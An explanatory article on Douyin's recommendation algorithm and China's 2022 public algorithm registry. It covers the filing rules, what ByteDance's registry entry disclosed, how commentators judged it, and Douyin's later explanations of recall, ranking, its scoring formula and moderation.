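# Douyin's recommendation algorithm and China's 2022 public algorithm registry

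## The 2022 rules and how the registry works

Douyin is a short-video app that the Chinese company ByteDance runs for users in mainland China. A recommendation algorithm uses data about users and videos to choose and order what each user sees in the app's main feed. In August 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, included Douyin's algorithm among the first thirty it listed in a public registry. The registry stems from rules that took effect that March, which say ByteDance must describe its algorithm to its users and, at greater length, to the state.

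ByteDance created TikTok, Douyin's sister app, for other countries. The two apps look alike, but the rules apply only to services provided within mainland China, so TikTok is not covered and does not file. A description of Douyin's algorithm is also not a description of TikTok's. According to Pekingnology's newsletter article on the registry, *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, the basic logic may be similar, but the platforms have probably diverged considerably.

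Large recommenders generally work in two stages, because a platform holds far more videos than a model could score at every swipe. In the first stage, recall, fast and fairly crude methods cut the pool to a short list of candidates, such as videos that resemble ones the user has finished or that people with similar habits liked. In the second stage, ranking, a heavier model estimates how likely the user is to watch each candidate to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. The system turns those estimates into a score and sorts the list. Further rules can then remove duplicates, space out similar clips or insert items that staff have chosen. A video that recall misses never gets a score, so an explanation of ranking alone is incomplete.

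### Where the rules came from

The rules are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), or the Provisions. The CAC issued them on 31 December 2021 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the 2022 rules back to Toutiao, another ByteDance app, which by 2016 was the most popular news app in China. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao simply matched people with what interested them and needed no editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, rebutted him that same month. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms, including a complaint about the "information cocoon", the usual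 Chinese term for a feed that narrows to what the user already likes. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

Vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements were real problems on such apps, but Sheehan thinks the party cared most about who decides what people read. When human editors chose the stories, there had always been somebody to hold responsible for promoting them. Other worries came later. In 2020, a magazine article caused an outcry over scheduling algorithms that were putting delivery riders in danger. The CAC's explanation of the Provisions, which Pekingnology quoted, listed discrimination, higher prices for loyal customers and induced addiction, and included "ideological security" among the things at stake.

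### What a company must do

The Provisions reach well beyond video feeds. In the English of Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), Article 2 covers "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms and four other kinds. Two lawyers, Wang and Yang, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, give working definitions of all five:

- Generative or synthetic algorithms make or edit text, images, sound or video.
- Personalised recommendation algorithms use data about users' attributes or behaviour to decide who receives what.
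- Ranking and selection algorithms set or adjust the order of content.
- Search and filtering algorithms match content to a query, or screen it against set conditions.
- Dispatching and decision-making algorithms match supply with demand or plan routes.

Douyin's feed is personalised, so its main transparency duty comes from Article 16. The company must tell users clearly that it uses such an algorithm, and must publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism "in a suitable manner". The rules set no further standard for how detailed this information must be. Article 12 only encourages companies to make their ranking and display rules easier to understand.

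Article 17 requires companies to offer users either a version of the service that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation. When a user turns it off, the company must stop it immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the system uses to record their characteristics. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the company must give them an explanation. An earlier draft would also have banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the four agencies dropped that phrase from the final text.

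Under Article 8, companies must review their models, data and results regularly, and may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. The article contains no test for addiction, such as a limit on hours or a pattern of use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a feed that holds people's attention breaks the rule.

The content duties also affect transparency. Article 6 requires companies to spread "positive energy", and Article 11 requires them to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and to fill prominent places, such as front pages and hot-search lists, with material that fits "mainstream value orientations". Because the rules provide for human intervention, even a complete account of the model would not fully explain what a Douyin user sees.

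Article 31 provides for a warning or public criticism, and an order to correct the problem, when a company breaches the articles on openness, user choice, addiction or filing, unless another law already sets a penalty. If the company refuses or the case is serious, the authorities order it to suspend information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is negligible for a company of ByteDance's size, but a suspension would be more serious because Douyin depends on new videos. The authorities handle breaches of the content duties in Articles 6 and 11 under other laws.

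### Filing an algorithm, step by step

The algorithm registry is the CAC's online filing system. It opened the day the Provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Companies use it to file, and the public can use it to look up information.

Of the services the Provisions cover, Article 24 requires only those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file. The Provisions define neither term. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, notes that companies have to rely on a definition from a CAC regulation on security assessments. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, live streaming and short video, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity. Douyin clearly qualifies, but the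 boundary is less clear for other firms. Wang and Yang advise them to assume that almost any service providing information to the public may count. The main text of the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, omits the limit, which goes further than Article 24.

A company must file within ten working days of launching the service. It must report any change in the filed information within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. The day before the Provisions took effect, the CAC issued a notice reminding companies of this duty, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022).

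According to the Guangzhou guide, a company first registers itself. It can file the algorithm and link it to a product only after officials accept that registration. It submits four documents in the process: a signed undertaking, a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment covering the algorithm's risks, and the text it proposes to publish.

Under Article 25, the CAC or its provincial office then has thirty working days to check the filing. If the materials are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry; if not, it refuses and gives the reason. Liu concludes from this that officials examine only the form of a filing, not its substance. In practice, the review may be a little less mechanical. Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023), a guide for companies whose products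 generate content with AI, warns that filing can take more than two months because of rounds of revision. Officials evidently read the documents and send them back, though the firm does not say what they usually object to.

The number does not amount to approval. Chinese legal scholars disagree over whether filing is a kind of licence. Liu reviews the rival views and argues that it is not, because the regulator collects and archives information, and filing neither grants nor removes rights. Officials have a separate power to investigate further under Article 28, which provides for security assessments and inspections. The company must supply technical and data support for these, and Article 29 requires the inspectors to keep commercial secrets. The CAC could therefore know more about Douyin than the registry contains. A company that obtains its number by hiding facts or submitting false material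 can lose it under Article 33.

Finally, under Article 26, the company must display its filing number prominently in its app or on its website and link to the published information. One example is *阿里云盘算法服务说明*, a notice from Alibaba's online storage service, Aliyun Drive. In a few short paragraphs, it describes an algorithm that detects banned content, listing its name, basic principle, operating mechanism, purpose and filing number, and the situations in which it runs. Wang and Yang counted 448 filings that the CAC had published in the main registry list by August 2024, most of them for personalised recommendation.

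### The full filing and the public entry

The public entry is a short description of the filed algorithm that anyone can read, while the full filing goes only to the regulator. The best guide to the difference is the registry's user manual, which the CAC posted on the filing site in February 2022. Pekingnology went through the manual field by field. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared it with the first public entries, which were usually a single page with six short fields. The table combines the two accounts.

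| Part of the filing | What the company enters | In the public entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, type, location, address, web link, monthly active users, licence | Name only |
| Product | Name, service offered, means of access, status, type of users, real-name registration, any prior government approval, description of each function | Name only |
| Algorithm: basic information | Type, name, launch date, version number, field of application | Type and name |
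| Security self-assessment | A file of up to 20 MB | No |
| Text meant for the public | A file of up to 20 MB | Yes |
| Algorithm: summary | Up to 200 characters, plus a usage scenario from a menu | Only what the public text repeats |
| Input data | Type of data; yes or no on biometric data; yes or no on identity data | No |
| Training data | Names and short descriptions of open-source and in-house data sets | No |
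| Algorithm strategy | Manual does not show this page | No |
| Risks and prevention | Manual does not show this page | No |

The two accounts disagree about whether companies must disclose their training data. In Sheehan and Du's account, a company must name each open-source and self-built data set it used to train the model and give its source. Pekingnology describes these fields as optional, so a company could leave them all blank. Sheehan and Du may be describing what the form asks for, and Pekingnology what can be left blank. Zhong Lun's later table of the form does not resolve this because it does not mark which fields are compulsory. The disagreement may matter less for Douyin than for a chatbot, since a video recommender learns largely from its own users' behaviour, and a company could answer truthfully by naming its interaction logs and adding a sentence about them.

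The yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. They reasonably cover biometric and identity data, which are sensitive, but not watch time, likes and skipped clips, from which a platform can infer a great deal about a person.

The manual omits the strategy and risk pages. Pekingnology guessed that "strategy" meant the measures Article 12 encourages, such as breaking up runs of similar content. Zhong Lun's table includes both pages, but in the version for algorithms that generate content. Its strategy page has three yes-or-no questions on whether the company processes training data, user input and output. Its risk page mostly covers labels on synthetic material and the handling of fake or harmful output, and ends with an explanation of no more than 200 words. A personalised feed raises different risks, so the version ByteDance filled in for Douyin probably had other questions, though perhaps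 in the same brief style.

Nothing in the manual suggests that companies hand over source code, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that the CAC gets it through the registry. The self-assessment reports are therefore the most likely place to find detail, though Sheehan and Du could not tell whether they were cursory or thorough. Zhong Lun tells its clients to cover the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies, then a risk assessment, the controls in place and a conclusion on security. A report that followed this outline would answer many of outsiders' questions about Douyin, but the CAC does not publish these reports.

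The company drafts the public text itself. Liu points out that the Provisions do not specify which filed information must be made public, so providers largely decide what to show. Zhong Lun advises them to follow what others in the industry have published and to meet the disclosure duty without giving away trade secrets or technical know-how.

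## What Douyin's 2022 entry disclosed and what observers concluded

The CAC published its first list of algorithms on 12 August 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Algorithm List in the Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System*. The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is a table of thirty algorithms from 24 companies, with about a sentence describing each. Seventeen choose content, products or jobs for individual users. Of the other thirteen, two edit video or turn speech into text, and the rest handle search, content filtering, ranking and deliveries. The list covers most of the big consumer platforms, including Tencent, Baidu, Weibo, Kuaishou and Meituan, along with six companies that belonged to Alibaba at the time.

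ByteDance has a single row, for the "Douyin personalised recommendation algorithm". The row covers three apps: Douyin, the video app Xigua, and Toutiao, the news app whose feed the *People's Daily* had criticised five years earlier. It does not show whether the three share a model or only a general method. The description may be so general partly because ByteDance needed it to fit both a news feed and a short-video feed.

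The public entry behind the row goes further, though not by much. In Pekingnology's English translation it is about 300 words long.

### What ByteDance wrote

ByteDance starts with the data that the algorithm uses: information about the user's device, their location and their behaviour in the app, including follows, searches, downloads, purchases, clicks and shares. Buying something can therefore change the feed. ByteDance doesn't explain how precise the location is, how long it keeps the records, or whether reading habits on Toutiao affect what someone sees on Douyin. Further down, it lists the data on which the algorithm is "mainly" based. This list leaves out searches and purchases and adds viewing time, likes, comments and dislikes. The first list may cover what the system collects and the second what counts most, but ByteDance doesn't explain the difference.

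The algorithm then picks items that may interest the user from a "candidate pool". ByteDance doesn't explain how videos get into the pool, a step called recall. Creators whose videos nobody sees would probably want to know this most. The format evidently allows companies to name their methods. In its public notice, *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, Alibaba's video site Youku names two recall methods for its search algorithm, an index that matches words and a neural network that matches items by similarity.

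The most useful sentence describes how ByteDance uses deep learning (training a neural network with many layers on past examples) to estimate the probability that a user will interact with an item. At this stage, the system predicts what the user will do and doesn't judge whether a video is good or true.

ByteDance does not reveal which interactions the model predicts or how much each one counts. The second omission is serious because these multipliers, called value weights, reflect the company's priorities and can reverse the order of two videos. Suppose a model predicts that a user has a 60% chance of finishing video A and a 1% chance of commenting on it, and a 40% chance of finishing video B and a 5% chance of commenting on it. If the platform counts both actions equally, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.45. If a comment counts ten times as much as a finished view, A scores 0.70 and B scores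 0.90, so B ranks first. The 2022 entry contains no weights or formula, although Douyin has since described a formula.

The objectives are just as vague. ByteDance mentions high-quality content and content that users may find interesting, but it doesn't define quality or discuss advertising income or time spent in the app. It gives no details of the model's design beyond the words "deep learning" and names no data sets. It also gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the predictions are or whether they are worse for some groups of users.

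Before showing the user any videos, ByteDance applies "sorting, scattering, intervention, and other mechanisms". Sorting and scattering mean ordering videos and spacing them out, as most large recommenders do. ByteDance doesn't define intervention, and this is the biggest gap in the entry, since the Provisions require companies to set up manual intervention. The word could cover an editor promoting a clip from state media, a rule that suppresses a topic, or a cap on videos from one creator. The entry does show that the model's scores aren't final, in contrast to Zhang Yiming's claim in 2016 that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief. It doesn't disclose who intervenes, on what grounds or how often. Tencent was more direct in its row of the August list, where it stated that its news app uses "intervention strategies" to order the top stories.

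ByteDance also describes a loop in which it samples users' behaviour, trains the model on the samples, and uses the results to update each user's profile and recommend new items. Feedback reaches the model in real time, so what someone watches can affect what they see next. The entry doesn't disclose how quickly an old interest fades or what a profile contains. The second omission matters in practice because users have a right to choose or delete their tags, and the entry doesn't list any.

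The most specific passage describes an "interest exploration" mechanism that ByteDance says it designed to avoid the information cocoon. Each recommendation includes "a certain portion" of material from categories the user hasn't often watched, and the system adds one random item every time it fetches content. This comes closest to a testable promise, but ByteDance doesn't specify the portion or the size of a batch. The random item could be one video in ten, which would be noticeable, or one in a hundred, which would hardly matter. ByteDance also doesn't explain what the random item is drawn from. A random pick from already popular videos would add much less variety than a pick from everything on the platform. Exploration also has an ordinary commercial use, because showing users new kinds of content helps reveal what else they might like.

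Some of the text looks like standard wording. Nearly the same sentence as ByteDance's about real-time feedback and continual adjustment appears in Youku's notice and in *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, the notice for Alibaba's live-shopping app Diantao. It's unclear who wrote it first, and Youku and Diantao both belong to Alibaba. Still, because the sentence fits a shopping app equally well, readers can learn little from it about Douyin in particular.

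### Trade secrets or common knowledge

The first news reports made the list sound far more dramatic. Pekingnology collected some of them, including a BBC headline about internet giants handing algorithm data to the government. Bloomberg's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) warned that the move might compromise closely guarded corporate secrets. The worry had some basis, since Meta and Google had successfully argued in the United States that their algorithms were business secrets, and outsiders didn't know how much code Chinese companies had shown the regulator in private.

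In the full Bloomberg story, which TechCentral republished, the competition lawyer Zhai Wei said that the companies had certainly given the CAC much more detail than it published, including some business secrets. He added that the CAC was asking only for basic information for now, but might seek more when it investigated alleged data violations. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, interviewed for *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022), said she knew of no other country with such a public list, but called the CAC's access to code "a big question mark".

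Pekingnology thought the headlines were overblown because the registry's user manual mostly calls for short descriptions and menu selections. Sheehan and Du also found no sign of source code in the filing process, so filing probably doesn't expose the software, though the CAC could still request it privately during an investigation. A rival such as Kuaishou would have learned nothing useful from Douyin's public entry.

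The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, thought the published information was much like what Facebook and YouTube already chose to publish about their own algorithms. The group was more concerned about the CAC, which holds more detailed data and has wide discretion to intervene. The group doubted that governments are better editors than businesses, and noted that managing search results is central to how China controls public opinion.

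Sheehan and Du were harsher about the public entries, which they found almost empty of meaningful detail. They gave the example of Weibo's "hot search" list of trending topics. Weibo said its algorithm adds up popularity in searches, discussions and sharing, then multiplies the total by a coefficient for the rate of interaction. Sheehan and Du accepted that this might be accurate, but thought someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed it. Douyin's entry is little harder to guess. Most of it would describe any large video recommender, and it lacks even a rough formula like Weibo's. The random item is perhaps the one detail an informed outsider might not have guessed.

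### What fuller disclosure looks like

Sheehan and Du compared the registry with model cards, short documents that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed for developers to describe their models. Like the full Chinese filings, many model cards cover training data, uses and sensitive information. But a model card typically also reports how well the model performs, often with separate results for different demographic groups, and is meant for both experts and ordinary readers. China's registry prioritizes security over performance, and citizens don't get the information needed to look for bias, so the government decides what counts as a risk. A model card for Douyin might show whether the system predicts the tastes of older or rural users less accurately, which ByteDance's entry doesn't disclose.

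They saw the closest legal parallel in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits and more transparency about recommendation algorithms. The law was too new in 2022 for them to judge its results. Still, an auditor can check a company's description against the system, which readers of Douyin's public entry cannot do.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's registry with the British register of algorithms in government. British public bodies publish a model's architecture and performance, its data sets, its risks and any impact assessments in records that anyone can search. However, nobody verifies these records. The police forces of Hampshire and Thames Valley promised an impact assessment for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, but hadn't added it as of 2025. The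 register also covers only public bodies, which have weaker reasons for secrecy than ByteDance. The comparison therefore shows what a fuller entry could contain, but not that a private company would fill it in honestly.

### What the regulator can do with the filings

The CAC probably knows more about Douyin's safeguards than the public does. Pi and colleagues examined the CAC's security self-assessment templates, which differ by type of algorithm. The template for personalised recommendation covers risk mitigation, users' rights, the "content ecosystem" and safeguards for diversity. It doesn't require the sections on model security and data security that generative AI companies must complete. If ByteDance answered similar questions in 2022, the CAC may have a longer account of the exploration mechanism than the few lines in the public entry.

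It is unclear whether officials can understand such an account. Sheehan and Du cited a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language in a meeting with the CAC. They added that even developers struggle to explain why a deep-learning system makes a particular recommendation, so a longer filing wouldn't necessarily help officials understand much more. More than three years later, Pi and colleagues still couldn't observe how officials verify technical submissions or whether they have the capacity to do so.

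This conflicts less than it seems to with the Internet Governance Project's picture of a knowledgeable and powerful regulator, because a regulator can have power over a platform without knowing much about its model. The CAC had Toutiao pulled from app stores for three weeks in 2018, before the registry existed. Technical ignorance limits finer control, such as telling ByteDance which weight to change and checking that it did so.

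Sheehan and Du still saw value in the registry. They argued that before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The CAC could learn from even a skeletal filing where it lacked information, then build on that filing with further demands. They compared the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which many people thought clumsy and futile until the government learned enough to tighten its control. The registry has grown since 2022, and officials have asked for much more information, but mostly from companies that make generative AI.

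### From recommenders to generative AI

According to Digital Policy Alert, the CAC published a list of 39 algorithms in April 2023. By then new rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated images, video and voices, had extended the filing duty, and rules on generative AI followed that summer. Liu counted 940 deep-synthesis filings by April 2024. Pi and colleagues found that the registry, which began with feeds like Douyin's, had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Generative AI accounted for nearly 88% of them, leaving about 700 for recommenders, search, ranking and the other older types.

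Pi and colleagues used the registry to map the industry, arguing that its records can be informative in bulk even when individual entries are poor. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. About three-quarters of the organisations had filed only one algorithm. The AI lab DeepSeek first appeared in a batch from June 2024, seven months before it became famous in January 2025. An observer following the lists could have noticed it then, though it would have been one obscure name among many.

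The number of registry entries is a rough guide to who is active and a less reliable one to how many distinct systems exist. ByteDance's single Douyin filing covers three apps, while Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own consumer products and once for business customers. Shenzhen also offers companies up to a million yuan for each algorithm they register, which may encourage some to file more than they otherwise would.

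The data are also awkward to use. Pi and colleagues found no public interface for searching or filtering entries, only Word documents that the CAC releases in batches. Liu, however, describes a public query function on the filing site, and Sheehan and Du used it to access the first entries. The site may have changed, or these accounts may refer to different tasks, since looking up one known algorithm is easier than exploring thousands.

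### Registration or licensing

As generative AI arrived, scholars began to disagree about whether the registry only records algorithms or also decides which ones may operate. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch. This fits her wider argument that China's recent AI rules offer the public little protection and do more to help the industry. Sheehan, by contrast, concluded that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them.

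The best evidence on the question comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the ChinaTalk newsletter, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality. Generative AI products for the public usually go through a second, much harder process, in which the company gives officials test accounts before launch and may have to retrain the model several times. A company can't exactly fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but the process can take a long time. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the second process.

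Sheehan's reading looks right for those products, because an official who can delay a launch indefinitely has most of the power of a licensing authority. Some caution is warranted, since Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article and the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted. Another 48 generative AI services completed the second process in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 46 further applications or functions went through a related registration.

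Douyin's recommender belongs to the older system, where filing is better described as a light requirement than as approval before launch. Pi and colleagues call the registry as a whole a form of "pre-market approval" and note that some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app. But their own comparison of the two tracks describes the review of an ordinary algorithm filing as only a procedural check. The Provisions also let a company file up to ten working days after launch, and Douyin had been running for years before the registry existed.

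## How Douyin has explained its algorithm since 2025

Douyin began to explain its algorithm more fully under pressure from regulators. On 24 November 2024, the CAC announced a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. It ran the campaign until 14 February 2025 with the three agencies that had issued the Provisions with it. According to *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* (Li, 2024), the campaign aimed to prevent information cocoons and make companies promote "healthy content". The agencies also targeted rigged trending lists, higher prices for loyal customers and the treatment of gig workers.

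Companies had until 31 December to check and correct their own systems, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024). Officials planned to verify the results in January and finish a deeper assessment by mid-February.

The agencies also issued a checklist, which the lawyer Cai Ming went through in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide from the law firm Guantao. A platform must let users see and manage the interest tags behind their feed. When someone taps "not interested", it must show less of that kind of content, and it must not keep pestering people who have switched recommendations off. It must also remove duplicates, spread out similar items and have a mechanism to prevent addiction, with results ready for inspectors. The checklist is more concrete than the Provisions, though Cai mentions no figure for how varied a feed must be. He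 advised companies to describe their measures against information cocoons and addiction in the text they file for publication, if necessary with flowcharts or pseudocode.

Douyin announced ten transparency measures on 3 January 2025, when officials were due to start verifying the companies' self-checks. The measures included a plan for a "safety and trust center", according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). The lifestyle app Xiaohongshu published an explanation of its own algorithm the same day, and the delivery company Meituan had published its rules in late December. The timing suggests that all three were responding to the campaign.

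Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, launched the Safety and Trust Center at an internet media forum on 30 March. EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025) describes the center as a website covering the algorithm's principles, the community rules, content moderation and user services. Douyin staff explained the site to visitors at an open day in Beijing on 15 April.

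That August, the internet regulator for Beijing ordered large platforms to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms. Douyin was in the first batch to comply, along with Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The Provisions had required almost the same disclosure since 2022. The main change was that the regulator collected the explanations in one section of its WeChat account, where people could find and compare them.

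By March 2026, Douyin had added an interactive demonstration to its site. The news site Huanqiu described it in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* (2026) as a set of animations that show the stages of a recommendation. Huanqiu also reported that the site had more than two million visits in under a year and that Douyin had held over 30 briefings for journalists and academics. Even if every visit came from a different person, the visitors would equal about one in 300 of Douyin's more than 600 million daily users.

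### Recall and the interest clock

The demonstration starts with recall, the step that ByteDance's 2022 entry left out. Users upload around 100 million videos a day, and Douyin uses a two-tower model to produce a short list. One neural network, or tower, turns data about a user into a vector, a list of numbers. A second network does the same for each video. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's vector is close to the vectors of videos the user is likely to respond to.

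An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how the matching can work. A user has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video has (0.8, 0.2) and a football video has (0.1, 0.9). One common measure of closeness multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The cooking video gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the football video gets 0.18, so the cooking video goes on the short list. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers usually have no meaning a person could name.

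The two networks are separate so that a platform can calculate the videos' vectors in advance. When someone opens the app, the platform then only has to look for the nearest ones. *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025), an article in the newsletter China's Next Wave based on Chinese sources, lists the two-tower model as one of several that Douyin has named, so videos may well reach the short list in other ways too.

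According to the same article, Douyin now barely relies on manual tags for either users or videos. The regulators' approach doesn't fit such a system well, because both the Provisions and the 2024 checklist give users control over their tags. If the system mostly represents a person's tastes as a vector, deleting a tag such as "football" may change the feed less than the user expects, and probably less than watching fewer football videos would.

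The next part of the demonstration shows the "interest clock", which adjusts recommendations for the time of day. Someone might want news at breakfast and comedy at midnight, and a model that averaged the two would make poor recommendations at both times. Visitors can turn the clock's hand and watch the recommendations change.

### Ranking

For ranking, Douyin describes a Wide and Deep model, a design that Google popularised. The model has two parts that work side by side:

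- The wide part is linear: it gives each feature, or combination of features, a weight and adds them up. It memorises pairings that have occurred often in past data, such as "people who finished this fishing video usually finish that one".
- The deep part is a neural network with several layers. It generalises, which means that it can make a reasonable guess about combinations that are rare or entirely new, such as a fishing fan and a newly uploaded video about tying knots.

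Each part compensates for a weakness in the other. A system that only memorised would repeat familiar pairings and could do little with new videos, while one that only generalised might recommend loosely related things that are wrong for the user. In the standard design, the model adds the two outputs and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

Douyin says the model estimates probabilities for many actions. China's Next Wave lists likes, dislikes, follows, favourites (saving a video for later), shares, comments, opening the comment section, and watching all or part of a video. Some signals come later, such as whether the user returns to a favourited video or searches for something related. This adds to the 2022 entry, which mentioned predicted interactions without naming them.

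As quoted by Feng in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, Douyin describes its recommendation process as finding correlations between user behaviour and content features "rather than understanding the content itself". The model can predict that people will share a video of a sunset without representing what is beautiful about it, and it can also predict that they will share a false rumour.

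### The scoring formula

Douyin gives its "recommendation priority formula" as the predicted probability of an action multiplied by the action's value weight. Since the model predicts many actions for each video, the full score is a sum:

priority = Σ (pₐ × wₐ)

Here pₐ is the probability that the user will take action *a*, wₐ is the value weight for that action, and Σ means adding up the results for all actions. A weight can be negative, so a video loses points if the user is likely to dislike it.

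Douyin has not published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Video A could be a ten-second prank, and video B a four-minute guide to fixing a tap.

| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Like | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Favourite | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
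| Dislike | −20 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| **Priority** | | | **0.51** | | **1.01** |

B wins easily, although the user is much more likely to finish A. Dislikes hurt A most. Only one viewer in 50 would dislike it, but with a weight of −20 this cancels two-thirds of the points A earns from being short and easy to finish. If only finishing counted, A would win by 0.60 to 0.35. A would also win, by 0.64 to 0.485, if all four actions counted equally, with a weight of 1 for the first three and −1 for a dislike. An outsider therefore can't work out from the formula alone which video Douyin would show first.

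The example also roughly follows Douyin's account of how its algorithm changed. When most clips lasted 15 seconds, the algorithm mainly aimed for a high completion rate, the share of viewers who watch to the end. That became a poor guide as people posted longer videos, which fewer viewers finish even when they are good. Douyin says it therefore moved to "multi-objective" recommendation, which combines goals including short-term engagement, longer-term satisfaction, quality and diversity.

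Some of those goals have little to do with the viewer. According to Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, which summarises Douyin's article on the formula, a video's score also reflects creators' earnings and the health of the platform's "ecosystem". Douyin's article describes the weights as the company's own understanding of which actions matter more, and says the company keeps adjusting them. Two users with the same habits could therefore see different feeds a month apart because staff had changed the weights.

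The predictions change much faster. Douyin says new feedback takes effect within minutes, so skipping a few videos could change a user's feed that same evening. The 2022 registry entry used only the phrase "real time".

### Adding variety

Sorting videos only by score tends to group similar ones together, because a user who is likely to enjoy one cat video is likely to enjoy another. Douyin describes two remedies, in addition to the "interest exploration" it mentioned in 2022.

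One is random perturbation, which usually means adding a small random amount to each score. In the example above, a random change of up to 0.1 in either direction could never lift video A over video B, but a change of up to 0.3 sometimes would. The demonstration has a slider for perturbation, and the list changes from uniform to varied as the visitor drags it. Because the demonstration uses virtual users, the slider illustrates the principle but doesn't show how much randomness a real feed contains.

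The other is scattering, a term ByteDance used in 2022 without explaining it. Han said at the launch that Douyin groups similar items, breaks the groups up and recombines them before the user sees the feed. ganhuoku.cn (2025), a small Chinese site that reported the launch, quoted him as saying this keeps content from becoming too dense or too uniform. By then scattering was also on the regulators' checklist, so the measure served inspectors as well as users.

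### The moderation layer

Douyin says that a separate moderation system has to constrain the recommender, because the recommender only tracks behaviour. Machines and human reviewers carry out a first, second and third review, and every published video gets some assessment. The more people a video reaches, the more often Douyin checks it and the stricter the standard becomes. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, since a harmful video does more damage when more people see it, but it also lets a video spread for a while before anyone looks at it closely.

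The most detailed account comes from Huxiu's *抖音凭什么管好算法？* (2026), an interview of nearly four hours with a Douyin operations employee whom the business outlet calls Liu Xiao, a pseudonym. Liu divided the work into four steps:

1. **Define.** Staff decide what to restrict: illegal content, content that offends public morals, and content that breaks the platform's own rules, such as copied videos.
2. **Identify.** Machines check every video for serious violations before publication, using separate models for problems such as rumours and online abuse. Specialist editors handle finance, medicine and international affairs.
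3. **Act.** Douyin can limit a video's reach, remove it or penalise the account.
4. **Communicate.** Douyin tells users which rule they have broken, because few will read its long community convention.

The middle category involves the most judgement. Liu gave the example of videos from parts of Shandong province in which families kowtow to their elders at New Year. The videos are legal, but commenters fight over whether the custom is backward. If feedback and surveys show that users dislike such a video, Douyin recommends it less, and the creator may lose most of the audience despite having done nothing wrong.

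Staff also promote content during heated news events. Under trial rules that Douyin issued for such events in May 2025, a team judges which content is a problem, software screens for false claims and extreme opinions, and operations staff give wider distribution to facts and "rational" views from authoritative media. The rules also discourage people at the centre of a controversy from making money from it straight away. Some legal scholars objected that no law forbids doing so. Liu replied that many such people had ruined their reputations for little money.

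This largely explains the word "intervention" in the 2022 entry. According to Huxiu's summary of Liu's account, a video's reach depends on user behaviour, safety checks, recommendation goals, quality, value orientation, manual rules and business decisions. Liu said more bluntly that Douyin would never launch an algorithm it couldn't control. Asked how advertising and shopping content enter the feed, he said that Douyin has to strike a balance because too much selling drives users away, but he didn't describe the mechanism.

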